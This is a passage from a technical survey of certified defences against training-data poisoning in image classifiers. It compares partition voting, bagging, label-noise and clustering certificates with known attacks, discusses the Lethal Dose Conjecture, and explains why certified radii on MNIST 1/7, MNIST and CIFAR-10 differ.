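Later work reports much higher success for the same attack. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient matching against 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, again with 1% of the training set poisoned. They tried all nine wrong classes for each picture, trained eight networks per attack, and found an average success rate of 78.94%. Part of the difference from 26% probably arises because their attacker knew the network's architecture,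 while the benchmark averages over three architectures, two of which the attacker has not seen. Their networks also trained for 40 passes over the data instead of 200, and all their targets came from one class.

Success rates varied widely around the average. The attack succeeded in all eight runs for nearly 59% of the 900 combinations of picture and target class, and in fewer than 40% of runs for about 17%. Xu and colleagues could predict much of this variation without running an attack, from how consistently clean networks classified the picture during training. Attacks on pictures with inconsistent predictions succeeded 93.83% of the time. For pictures that clean networks almost always classified correctly, the success rate was as low as 47.28% for some target classes. Certified radii probably follow a similar pattern, since a picture on which clean models disagree also tends to have a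 small vote gap.

The 2020 benchmark is still in use. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned training data, follows its protocol with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures and adds looser limits of 16 and 22 per pixel. *Checkerboard* (2026), which introduces a clean-label backdoor attack, states its budgets both as a share of the whole training set and as a share of the target class. For example, 500 poisoned pictures from one CIFAR-10 class are 1% of the training set but 10% of that class. A backdoor's success rate counts only test pictures with the trigger, so it gives no upper bound for a certificate about clean test pictures.

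### How wide the gap is

For linear classifiers, the results of known attacks are fairly close to the proven bounds. The gap is three percentage points for the 2017 bound on MNIST 1/7 with known centres, and less than ten for label noise on the same task. In both cases, the loss or the prediction depends on the training data simply enough that the researchers could calculate a near-optimal attack.

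For neural networks on CIFAR-10, the poisoning sizes that certificates cover barely overlap with those that known attacks use. Deep Partition Aggregation with 50 parts has a median certified radius of nine insertions or deletions, which covers four modified images, while gradient matching modifies 500. In the configurations described earlier, even a unanimous vote would not certify a prediction against 500 modifications. The most it could certify is 250 for Deep Partition Aggregation with 1,000 parts and 327 for bagging on pretrained features.

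Some of this gap arises because the proofs assume that one poisoned image controls a base model's vote. For label flips, EnsembleCert showed how much larger the certified radius can be without this assumption.

The attacks are also weaker than they could be. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark, a single new method raised the best success rate for training from scratch from under 3% to 26%. It also takes far less computation. Geiping and colleagues, who developed it, report that it takes the equivalent of about one pass over the training data, while the previous attack that worked on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch took the equivalent of 8,893.

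The attacker in these experiments is also far more restricted than the one in the proofs. Gradient matching keeps every label correct and every pixel close to its original value, while the certificates for data splitting and bagging cover any picture with any label. An attacker without those restrictions could add the target picture with a wrong label, and Geiping and colleagues note that deep networks can fit arbitrary training data. Against an undefended network, this attacker would probably need far fewer than 500 points. The gap between attack and proof for arbitrary insertions may therefore be much smaller than in the published figures.

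Xu and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the share of poison needed to move a network to a particular set of weights that misclassifies the target image. They can do this without running an attack, and the bound helps predict which images are hard to poison. It is not a certificate, because another set of weights might also misclassify the image and be easier to reach.

Finally, the attacks and the certificates mostly concern different classifiers. The CIFAR-10 success rates are for single, undefended networks, and the certified radii are for ensembles, so the success rates are weak evidence of how robust the ensembles are. To measure the ensembles' true robustness, researchers would need to attack them directly, with knowledge of how they divide the data and with budgets both just above the certified radius and far above it.

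## Why certified radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ so much

Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains each base model on a separate part of the data and combines their predictions by vote, has a median certified radius of 448 on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10. The training sets are similar in size, with 60,000 and 50,000 images. Most of the difference in radius comes from how many examples each base model needs to make useful predictions, which limits how many parts the developer can divide the data into.

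### Fifty digits and fifty photographs

Levine and Feizi used the same small network architecture for both datasets. With about 50 training images, it classified 77% of MNIST test images correctly but only 23% of CIFAR-10 test images, where random guessing would give 10%. Even with 1,000 training images, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56%, not far above the 50% it reached on MNIST with 20.

Fifty examples are about five per class. Five handwritten 4s on a blank background give a fair idea of what a 4 looks like, but five photographs of birds may show different species in different poses, and a network may learn to recognise the sky instead of the birds.

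If the developer splits *N* images into parts of *n* images each, there are *N*/*n* votes. When the winning class leads by a share *g* of the votes, the certified radius is about

(*g*/2) · (*N*/*n*).

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images *N* | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Images per base model *n* | 50 | 1,000 |
| Votes *N*/*n* | 1,200 | 50 |
| Lead *g* at the median radius | 75% | 36% |
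| Median certified radius | 448 | 9 |

MNIST supports 24 times as many votes as CIFAR-10, and the lead, as a share of the votes, is about twice as wide, so the radius is 50 times as large. Splitting the CIFAR-10 training set into smaller parts would give more votes, but the lead would shrink faster than the number of votes grew. A better voting rule changes little; Finite Aggregation, by Wang and colleagues, raised certified accuracy by at most 3.05 percentage points on MNIST and 3.87 on CIFAR-10.

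### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes the same ratio, *N*/*n*, as the limit for every defence, where *n* is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs.

The exact conjecture concerns one test image *x*₀ with most likely label *y*₀. Let *n* be the smallest number of clean examples with which some learner predicts *y*₀ with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture is that, for any learner and any training set of size *N*, an attacker can make *y*₀ no more likely than a random guess using, on average, at most a constant times *N*/*n* insertions and deletions.

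The attacker knows the distribution that the clean examples come from. The definition covers only learners whose predictions depend on the training data, since a program that always answers "frog" would otherwise be an exception. The limit applies to each test image separately because some are harder than others. On MNIST, for example, 1s are usually easy to learn, while 6s, 8s and 9s are easier to confuse.

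If a learner needed 50 examples for an MNIST digit and 1,000 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, the limits would be on the order of 1,200 and 50 poisoned points. These values of *n* are only the part sizes from the table, and a better learner might need fewer examples, which would raise the limits.

The reasoning behind the ratio is that when *N*/*n* of the *N* training points are poisoned, a random sample of *n* points contains one poisoned point on average. The attacker can therefore interfere with nearly every sample that is just large enough to learn from.

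### The proved cases

The paper analyzes three artificial tasks. In the easiest, the learner has perfect features, so it can tell which images belong together and only has to learn the names of the *K* classes. This takes on the order of *K* examples. An attacker who swaps the labels of two classes changes about 2/*K* of the training set and causes every admissible learner to swap its answers for those classes.

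In the hardest task, the images have nothing in common, so the learner can only memorise them. With *M* possible images, learning takes on the order of *M* examples, and the attacker has to change about 1/*M* of the data.

The third task is more realistic. Each of the *K* classes is a round Gaussian cloud of points, and the correct label is the class with the nearest centre. Let Δ, between 0 and 1, measure how clear the choice is between the nearest centre and the second nearest. Learning requires at least on the order of *K*/Δ examples, and poisoning about Δ/*K* of the training set defeats any admissible learner.

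A more general argument compares two possible data distributions, *U* and *V*, that give *x*₀ different correct labels. Let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. A learner needs at least 0.5/δ examples to give one answer at least 50 percentage points more often under *U* than under *V*. An attacker can make a training set drawn from *U* indistinguishable from one drawn from *V* by changing an average share δ of its examples. With δ = 0.01, the learner needs at least 50 examples, and the attacker has to change about 600 of 60,000.

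This is not a general proof because 0.5/δ is only a minimum. Depending on how *U* and *V* differ, telling them apart can take up to about 1/δ² examples. In that case, *N*/*n* is well below the number of points this attack needs, and some defence might tolerate more than the conjecture allows. The same problem seems to affect the Gaussian case when Δ is small.

### Testing the conjecture with better learners

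If the conjecture is right and voting comes close to the limit, a learner that needs half as much data should double the certified radius. The experiments with better data augmentation fit this prediction. They doubled the radius on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the German traffic signs, and their base models needed only half as many training images on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as many on the traffic signs, to match the accuracy of the old ones. The new models were also trained with smaller batches and for at least three times as many passes over their data, so augmentation may not account for the whole increase in radius.

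The conjecture also predicts that any defence much stronger than partition voting must use a more data-efficient learner. The nearest-neighbour classifier of Jia, Liu and colleagues was a good test of this because, on CIFAR-10, it tolerated far more poisoned points than Deep Partition Aggregation when low clean accuracy was acceptable. It compares images by the directions of their edges instead of by raw pixels. Partition voting became about as robust as that classifier when its base models used the same edge features and took a vote among nearby training images.

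### A smaller contrast under known attacks

Known attacks on overall accuracy do more damage on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but far less than fifty times as much. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* compares published results for attacks with 3% poison. Against similar small networks, one attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points on MNIST and 4.3 on CIFAR-10. A stronger attack raised it by 9.6 points for a small network on MNIST and 13.7 for a deeper one on CIFAR-10.

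These figures measure average damage, while a certified radius concerns the smallest attack that could change the prediction for one image. Better attacks might also widen the difference. The fifty-fold contrast reflects what can be proved with one method, and nobody has yet shown that CIFAR-10 classifiers are fifty times easier to poison.

### Trusting the images

The contrast almost disappears with Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised variant of partition voting, which assumes that the attacker can change only labels.

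The developer first trains a feature extractor on all the training images without their labels. For MNIST, Levine and Feizi used RotNet, which learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated. For CIFAR-10, they used SimCLR, which learns to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image. The developer then sorts the images by their pixel values, an order that a label flip cannot affect, and assigns them in turn to *k* parts. Each base model learns to classify the shared features using the labels in its part, and the models vote as usual.

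| Dataset | Parts *k* | Labels per base model | Mean accuracy of a base model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median radius in label flips | Ceiling *k*/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 | 125 |
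| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 | 500 |

With 50 labels each, the CIFAR-10 base models are right 76% of the time, up from 23% and close to the MNIST figure. The median radius is 392 flips on CIFAR-10 and 485 on MNIST, mostly because CIFAR-10 is split into 1,000 parts and MNIST into 1,200. Going from 50 parts to 1,000 lowers clean accuracy by less than two points.

The shared features help much less on MNIST because its base models could already learn from 50 raw images. The median radius rose from 448 to 485, but only to 460 when Levine and Feizi kept the original rule for assigning images to parts, so most of the increase comes from making the parts equal in size.

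The CIFAR-10 certificate for 392 label flips holds only if the images are clean. SimCLR learned from the same 50,000 images, so a single inserted image could alter the features that all 1,000 base models use.

Once the features are trustworthy, splitting the data may be unnecessary. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used the same SimCLR features to certify a single model trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels. Their model is a support vector machine that stands in for an infinitely wide neural network. They regularise it so strongly that every training image gets the same weight, whatever its label. With two classes, the prediction is then the sign of

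Σᵢ *y*ᵢ *Q*(*x*ᵢ, *x*),

where *y*ᵢ = ±1 is a training label and *Q* measures the similarity between a training image and the test image. The best attack is to flip the labels that contribute most to the winning side, one after another, until the sign changes. If the sum is 10 and the largest contributions are 0.05 each, every flip lowers it by 0.1, so 100 flips bring it to zero and the next one changes the prediction.

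This model still had non-trivial certified accuracy at up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training set, while Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 models cannot certify more than 500 flips. In several experiments by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, a single model had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same type of model trained on separate parts of the training set. However, the strong regularisation can reduce clean accuracy.

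### Features learned from other data

A developer who can't trust the training images can take features from a network trained on other data. Jia and colleagues did this with an ImageNet network to raise bagging's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Unlike the certificate for label flips, theirs allows the attacker to insert or alter CIFAR-10 images, because these don't influence the features. However, it relies on the large assumption that the pretrained network is clean. A radius of 100 would be 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but this percentage leaves out the pretraining images, which also affect the classifier and are about 25 times as numerous.

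In the conjecture's terms, pretraining lowers *n* because the learner no longer starts from nothing. Whether a developer should accept the larger radius depends on which data an attacker could more easily access.

### Traffic signs and the size of a class

On German traffic signs, which have 43 classes, Deep Partition Aggregation with 50 parts has a clean accuracy of 89.20% and a median radius of 20 insertions or deletions, more than twice the CIFAR-10 figure. When the images are trusted and an attacker can change only labels, the method with 400 parts has a clean accuracy of 95.80% and a median radius of 176 label flips, less than half the CIFAR-10 figure.

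The radius is more informative when compared with the size of a class, because an attacker who wants a classifier to misread one kind of sign mainly has to outweigh the genuine examples of that sign. The table uses the largest median radius that Levine and Feizi report for each dataset and threat model.

| Dataset | Average images per class | Insertions or deletions | Share of a class | Label flips | Share of a class |
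|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6,000 | 509 | 8.5% | 645 | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 9 | 0.18% | 392 | 7.8% |
| Traffic signs | 912 | 20 | 2.2% | 176 | 19.3% |

The traffic signs have the smallest radius for label flips by raw count, but the largest as a share of a class. Suppose the features were good enough that each kind of sign formed its own cluster, and the classifier named each cluster by its most common label. For a sign with the average 912 images, 457 flips to the same wrong label would rename the cluster. A radius of 176 is more than a third of that number. Signs with fewer images would need fewer flips.

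The number of classes also affects how many parts the training data can be split into while leaving each network enough images to learn from. With 50 parts, each network trains on about 18 images of each traffic sign and reaches 74% accuracy. With 100 parts, it trains on about nine of each and reaches 36%, and the median radius falls from 20 to 4. Networks on CIFAR-10 need far more examples of each class, since even 100 per class give only 56% accuracy, but 18 images of each of the 43 signs still add up to nearly 800 images per network.

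Class size matters in the same way for the retinal scans that Sosnin and colleagues used. About 600 wrong labels cancelled the guaranteed benefit of retraining. These were 10% of a batch, but 20% of the batch's scans that showed the new abnormality.

### Larger image sets and pretrained encoders

A larger dataset doesn't help if the task becomes harder at the same rate. Wang and Feizi applied partition voting to the downsampled ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 but 1,000 classes. A single network was 52.53% accurate. Splitting the data into three parts lowered accuracy to 35.92%. Three votes can certify robustness to at most one poisoned image. With 16 parts, accuracy was 18.29%, although each network still trained on about 80,000 images.

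The loss was smaller when a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the top 100 guesses. Accuracy then fell from 97.03% with one network to 83.17% with 16 parts.

With 16 parts, the maximum certified radius of eight understates the protection against some attacks. Wang and Feizi planted a one-pixel backdoor in 1,281 training images, and it succeeded 67.36% of the time against a single network but only 0.35% of the time against the vote. A more visible 16 × 16 pixel patch needed only 384 poisoned images to succeed 97.25% of the time against the same vote.

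More recent work gets useful guarantees on harder images by starting from very large pretrained models. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) introduces LeFCert, a defence for classifiers that learn each new class from only a few labelled pictures. LeFCert uses a model trained on both images and text, so each class's text description serves as a reference point that poisoned pictures cannot change.

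On CIFAR-FS, a few-shot benchmark of small photographs, LeFCert had a certified accuracy of 96% at a poisoning size of 3. This was a relative improvement of 60% over Deep Partition Aggregation, which implies that the older method certified about 60%. On Tiered-ImageNet, which has more varied photographs, LeFCert reached 92% at the same size. One variant still certified 48% at a size of 7, where all the methods it was compared with had fallen to zero. These radii are much smaller than 392 or 448, but three poisoned pictures are a much larger share of the data when each class has so few labelled ones.

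## What results on MNIST 1/7 show and what they hide

In Levine and Feizi's main results for ten-digit MNIST, the largest median radius is 645 label flips, or 1.1% of the training set. On MNIST 1/7, they certify 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of that task's training set. The MNIST 1/7 figure comes from a far simpler classifier, and most of the difference is due to the task.

### From one added picture to a standard benchmark

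In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked SVMs on three pairs of MNIST digits, including 7 and 1, with 100 training images. SVMs separate two classes, so a pair of digits suited them. The task may be slightly older, since *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* lists a 2011 paper by the same researchers among those that used it. Steinhardt and colleagues used all 13,007 training images of the two digits for their 2017 bound on average loss, and Koh and colleagues used the same task when they attacked outlier filters. Rosenfeld and colleagues said they chose it to follow earlier work, but they used it for guarantees on individual images instead of averages.

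Later researchers often chose MNIST 1/7 to save computation. Jia and colleagues used it to compare bagging with two defences that were too slow to run on full MNIST, because these defences train each of their many classifiers on the whole training set. Weber and colleagues also used the task, as did Zhang and colleagues. Rose and Oprea adopted it from them, along with a similar task that keeps only the airplanes and birds of CIFAR-10.

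"MNIST 1/7" has referred to training sets of very different sizes. *What Distributions are Robust* criticises earlier work for testing attacks on small subsamples of MNIST 1/7 without comparing them to other attacks.

### Two clusters and one question

For their result on MNIST 1/7, Levine and Feizi used partition voting with the largest possible number of parts, 13,007, each containing one label. The threat model allows only label flips, so the defender can trust the images.

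The defender sorts the training images into two clusters without using the labels. The method, 2-means clustering, starts from two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Each base model then uses the clusters and one labelled training image. It gives a test image the same label as that training image if both fall in the same cluster, and the other label if they don't.

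There are only two ways to name the clusters, and each training label supports one of them. The defender can therefore count the labels and adopt the naming that more of them support, without running 13,007 models.

The vote counts follow from the published radius. With 13,007 votes, the lead must be odd, and only a lead of 11,905 gives a radius of 5,952. So 12,456 labels support the winning naming and 551 support the reverse. In the worst case, every flipped label moves a vote from the winning naming to the reverse.

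| Labels flipped | Votes for the original naming | Votes for the reverse | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,456 | 551 | 95.5% |
| 5,952 | 6,504 | 6,503 | 95.5% |
| 5,953 | 6,503 | 6,504 | 4.5% |

Every test image has the same radius, 5,952, because the vote decides the clusters' labels and the test image doesn't affect it. A clearly written 1 gets this radius, and so do a smudged 1 almost halfway between the cluster centres and the roughly 97 test images that the classifier gets wrong.

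The certified accuracy curve is therefore flat at 95.5% up to 5,952 flips and zero beyond that. The radius is exact, since one more flip changes the prediction. The attack that changes one prediction changes all of them, so the curve is the same whether the attacker has a separate budget for each test image or one budget for the whole test set.

Little more robustness to label flips is possible. Suppose one attack flips any 6,503 of the 13,007 training labels and a second attack flips the other 6,504 instead. The two resulting sets of labels are opposites, so a learner that treats the names "1" and "7" alike must make opposite predictions from them. One of the two attacks therefore changes the learner's original prediction. No such learner can have a radius above 6,503, and two clusters already reach 92% of that limit.

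These results are possible because the images of 1s and 7s form two clusters even without labels. Labels are needed only to tell which cluster is which, and a single training label chosen at random would do this correctly 95.8% of the time. In the terms of the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the learner needs about one clean example, so we would expect it to tolerate thousands of flips. A large radius for label flips on this task is therefore weak evidence that a defence would work on classes that separate less neatly, and no evidence about inserted images, which can move the cluster centres.

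The undefended network that Rosenfeld and colleagues trained classified 99.1% of the test images correctly, making about 19 errors compared with the simple classifier's 97. A harder and, on this task, probably more useful question is how much poisoning a classifier can withstand while staying above 95.5% accuracy.

### Label noise with borrowed features

The label-noise defence of Rosenfeld and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 94.5% on MNIST 1/7. Its best certified accuracy is 89.18% at 100 label flips and below 70% at 2,000 flips, or 15.4% of the labels. A classifier that groups the images into two clusters does better at every attack size, probably because it uses the labels only to decide which cluster is which digit, while the label-noise classifier uses them to estimate 50 weights.

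Those 50 weights apply to 50 features from a network that Rosenfeld and colleagues trained on the other eight digits. The certificate does not cover changes to the 46,993 labelled images of those digits in the MNIST training set, so 15.4% is a share of the 1s and 7s only. Leaving them out may be reasonable if the developer has a clean collection of similar images, but the assumption is easy to miss in a plot with the number of flips on its axis. The two-cluster classifier uses no outside data.

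On ten-digit MNIST, no other handwritten digits were left to learn features from, so the features were weaker, and clean accuracy was below 60%. The drop from 94.5% has two causes, more classes and weaker features, and the published results don't separate their effects.

They also found that a stronger penalty on large weights raised certified accuracy on MNIST 1/7 at almost every attack size, though it moderately reduced clean accuracy. This result also failed to hold with ten classes, where the stronger penalty made little difference. They suspect that their estimate of the noise in the data, which sets the strength of the penalty, was inaccurate with ten classes.

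### Separability, spread and constraint size

The clusters explain why false labels do so little damage. The best evidence on added images comes from *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, which tests four strong attacks on linear classifiers with no outlier filter. The attacker tries to raise the overall error by adding 3% poison, which is 390 images on MNIST 1/7. On any one dataset, the attacks mostly did about the same damage, but the damage varied greatly between datasets.

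The paper relates this variation to three quantities. A linear classifier reduces each image *x* to one number, the weighted sum *w*·*x* of its pixel values, and all three quantities describe these numbers for the classifier trained on clean data.

- **Separability** is the distance between the averages of the two classes: Sep = |E[*w*·*x* for 1s] − E[*w*·*x* for 7s]|.
- **Spread** is the standard deviation within a class: SD = √(*p*₁Var₁ + *p*₇Var₇), where *p*₁ and *p*₇ are the shares of the two classes and Var₁ and Var₇ their variances.
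- **Constraint size** is the range open to the attacker: Size = max *w*·*x* − min *w*·*x*, over all points that the attacker may add.

Doubling all the weights would double all three quantities without changing any prediction, so only their ratios can be compared across datasets. The table gives the results for linear SVMs. Adult consists of census records, and filtered Enron is the Enron email data without the 3% of emails nearest the boundary.

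| Dataset | Error without poison | Rise in error (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6/9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4/9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The average 1 and the average 7 are more than six standard deviations apart, and a poisoned image can range over only about four times that distance. On Enron, the classes overlap much more, and a poisoned email can range over roughly 100 times the distance between their averages.

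A bound in the paper shows why these quantities should matter. For an SVM with a small penalty on its weights, the error after the best possible attack with budget ε is at most about

(average clean loss) + ε(1 + Size).

This has the same form as the 2017 bound of Steinhardt and colleagues. The first term is small when the classes are compact and far apart, and a small constraint size limits the second.

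The paper finds the best attack exactly for a simplified case. The data are single numbers drawn equally often from two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance *g* apart. The learner chooses a threshold and which side of it to call positive. The best attack needs at most two different points, one at each end of the permitted range and both with the wrong label. A small budget only shifts the threshold, but a large enough one reverses the two sides, and the error jumps from Φ(−*g*/2σ) to Φ(*g*/2σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For *g* = 6σ, the error rises from 0.13% to 99.87%. A reversal does more damage when the classes are well separated, but it is also harder to cause.

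Low error on clean data does not explain the robustness of MNIST 1/7. Filtered Enron has a lower clean error but is the easiest dataset to damage, while Adult has a clean error of 21.5% that barely rises under poisoning.

The paper cautions that its experiments show correlation, not causation. It suggests a causal link based on the mathematical results and on MNIST 1/7 experiments in which gradually changing one quantity, with the other held fixed, gradually changed the damage. The ratios also don't order the datasets perfectly, since both are slightly higher for 6/9 than for 1/7, yet poisoning does slightly more damage on 6/9.

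Two more experiments fit the explanation. Outlier filters on Enron raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11, and the damage fell from 31.9 to 25.6 points. On the truck and ship classes of CIFAR-10, linear classifiers became harder to poison as the network that supplied their features improved, and the correlation between the damage and each ratio was −0.98. Good features can therefore make a pair of photograph classes behave more like a pair of digits, as long as nobody has poisoned the network that produces them.

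The most practical comparison for a reader of benchmark results is between 1/7 and 4/9. Both are two-class tasks from MNIST, but the same amount of poison does almost three times as much damage to 4/9.

### Bagging's 91.1% against zero

Jia and colleagues introduce their bagging certificate by comparing results across benchmarks. Bagging certifies 91.1% of test images on ten-digit MNIST against 100 poisoned examples, while two earlier methods certify 0% on the "simpler" MNIST 1/7. The argument seems to be that a method that fails on the easy task would also fail on the hard one.

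An attack size of 100 is 0.17% of the full training set but 0.77% of the 1s and 7s, so the earlier methods faced an attack more than four times as large relative to their data.

More importantly, the settings alone explain both zeros. One of the earlier methods, the differential-privacy guarantee of Ma and colleagues, covers examples that the attacker inserts, deletes or modifies, but it bounds only the average accuracy. Jia and colleagues set its privacy parameter to 0.3 so that its accuracy without poison would be comparable to bagging's. At that setting, 50 poisoned examples multiply the guaranteed accuracy by at most e^(−15), or about 3 × 10^(−7), so the result would round to zero on any dataset.

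The other method extends the label noise of Rosenfeld and colleagues to pixels. It turns every pixel black or white, then flips each pixel and label with probability 0.3. Its certificate is a number of altered values, which Jia and colleagues convert to whole examples by dividing by 785, the number of values in an MNIST image and its label. With 1,000 trained classifiers, even a unanimous vote certifies only about four altered values under the formula for label noise, and perhaps eight with an exact calculation. Both are far below the 785 needed to certify one whole example, however easy the digits are to tell apart.

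A reference to Rosenfeld and colleagues' result on MNIST 1/7 at an attack size of 100 can therefore mean either 0%, for 100 completely rewritten examples, or 89.18%, for 100 flipped labels.

Jia and colleagues also ran all three methods on MNIST 1/7, without the transformed copies of images they used elsewhere. Bagging certified 96.95% of the test images against 50 poisoned examples, and the other two methods again certified none. This is better evidence for bagging than the headline comparison, because the data and attack size are the same for all three methods. Bagging's result is also higher than the accuracy of the two-cluster classifier, and it holds against an attacker who can modify images. But with 1,000 models, each trained on a subsample of 50 images, bagging cannot certify against more than 171 modified examples on this task.

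The next table puts the main guarantees for individual images on MNIST 1/7 beside the average guarantee from the same comparison.

| Method | What the attacker may change | Attack size | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters (Levine and Feizi) | Labels | 5,952 | 95.5% |
| Label noise (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | Labels | 100 | 89.18% |
| Bagging (Jia and colleagues) | Whole examples | 50 | 96.95% |
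| Label and pixel noise (same comparison) | Whole examples | 50 | 0% |
| Differential privacy (same comparison) | Whole examples | 50 | 0%, on average |
| Subsamples with pixel noise (Rose and Oprea) | Training images and the test image, each by a distance of up to 1 | 260 | Over 45% |

The defences in these rows cannot be ranked by attack size or by accuracy. The first method has by far the largest radius but does not certify against even one inserted image. The last result is below the 52.5% accuracy of a constant classifier, but it is the only one that covers a backdoor trigger.

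### What a small task makes possible

MNIST 1/7 is still useful, mainly because it requires less computation than full MNIST. Mohgaonkar and colleagues wanted an exact certificate for kernel regression, which predicts from the similarities between images and behaves like a very wide neural network. The calculation uses a table of the similarities between every pair of training images, which has about 169 million entries for the 1s and 7s and 3.6 billion for all ten digits. The table must then be inverted, which usually takes time proportional to the cube of the number of images, so this step would take almost 100 times as long for full MNIST.

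They therefore used only MNIST 1/7 to certify kernel regression without splitting the data. The single model still had a certified accuracy close to 80% at the number of label flips where the best ensemble, with ten parts, had fallen to zero. They could not have obtained this result the same way on a larger dataset.

Having two classes also makes it easy to find the exact number of flips that changes a base model's vote for the heavily regularised SVM of Mohgaonkar and colleagues. With ten classes, finding the number of flips that produces a vote for a particular class is NP-hard, so they compute upper and lower bounds, which largely coincide in their experiments.

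Even MNIST 1/7 is too big for some exact methods. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* uses at most 320 training examples. For label flips, its search can sometimes prove an attack optimal by trying every combination, but only for budgets of up to about four flips. MNIST 1/7 has 85 million ways to flip just two labels, which is more than the number of ways to flip five in the paper's 100-point dataset.

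Researchers can also compare a new certificate on MNIST 1/7 with an existing attack at the same budget, because earlier work used the same 13,007 images for attacks, average bounds and individual certificates. On a new benchmark, someone would have to develop the attacks first.

### The task in recent papers

Recent papers tend to use harder datasets alongside MNIST 1/7, which shows where MNIST 1/7 results are misleading. Rose and Oprea found that label noise helped only on their two-class tasks. On MNIST 1/7, heavy noise on both pixels and labels extended the certified radius to 3.5% of the training set, or about 455 examples. If they had tested only two-class tasks, they would have had good reason to recommend label noise in general.

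Mohgaonkar and colleagues report a similar mismatch. With their SVM, the median radius on MNIST 1/7 and CIFAR-10 hardly depended on the number of parts until the parts became very small. On ten-digit MNIST, it fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The similarity between MNIST 1/7 and CIFAR-10 is probably a coincidence.

Some researchers do not use MNIST 1/7. Sosnin and colleagues compared their interval method with earlier defences against label flips on all ten MNIST digits, and used retinal scans for their two-class problem.

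### What to report with a result

A paper that reports certified accuracy on MNIST 1/7 should also report the clean accuracy and the constant classifier's accuracy of 52.5%. It should give the attack size both as a number and as a share of the training set, because some studies use only a small sample of the 13,007 images. It should specify in the threat model whether the attacker can change images as well as labels. If the features come from other data, the paper should identify that data and state whether the certificate assumes the data is clean.

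Any new defence against label flips should also be compared with the two-cluster baseline. That baseline takes almost no computation, and a method that certifies less at a lower clean accuracy has no demonstrated advantage on this task yet. Testing on a second pair, such as 4 and 9, would show how much of the result depends on the choice of digits, and testing on all ten digits would show whether it holds with more classes.

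On MNIST 1/7, the label-noise defence has a clean accuracy of 94.5%. Its certified accuracy is 89.18% at 100 label flips (0.8% of the 13,007 labels) and below 70% at 2,000 flips (15.4%). These figures assume that the attacker cannot alter the images or the data for the other eight digits, from which the features are learned. For comparison, a constant classifier reaches 52.5%, and a classifier based on two clusters reaches 95.5% at up to 5,952 flips. On all ten digits, the defence uses different features and its clean accuracy is below 60%.
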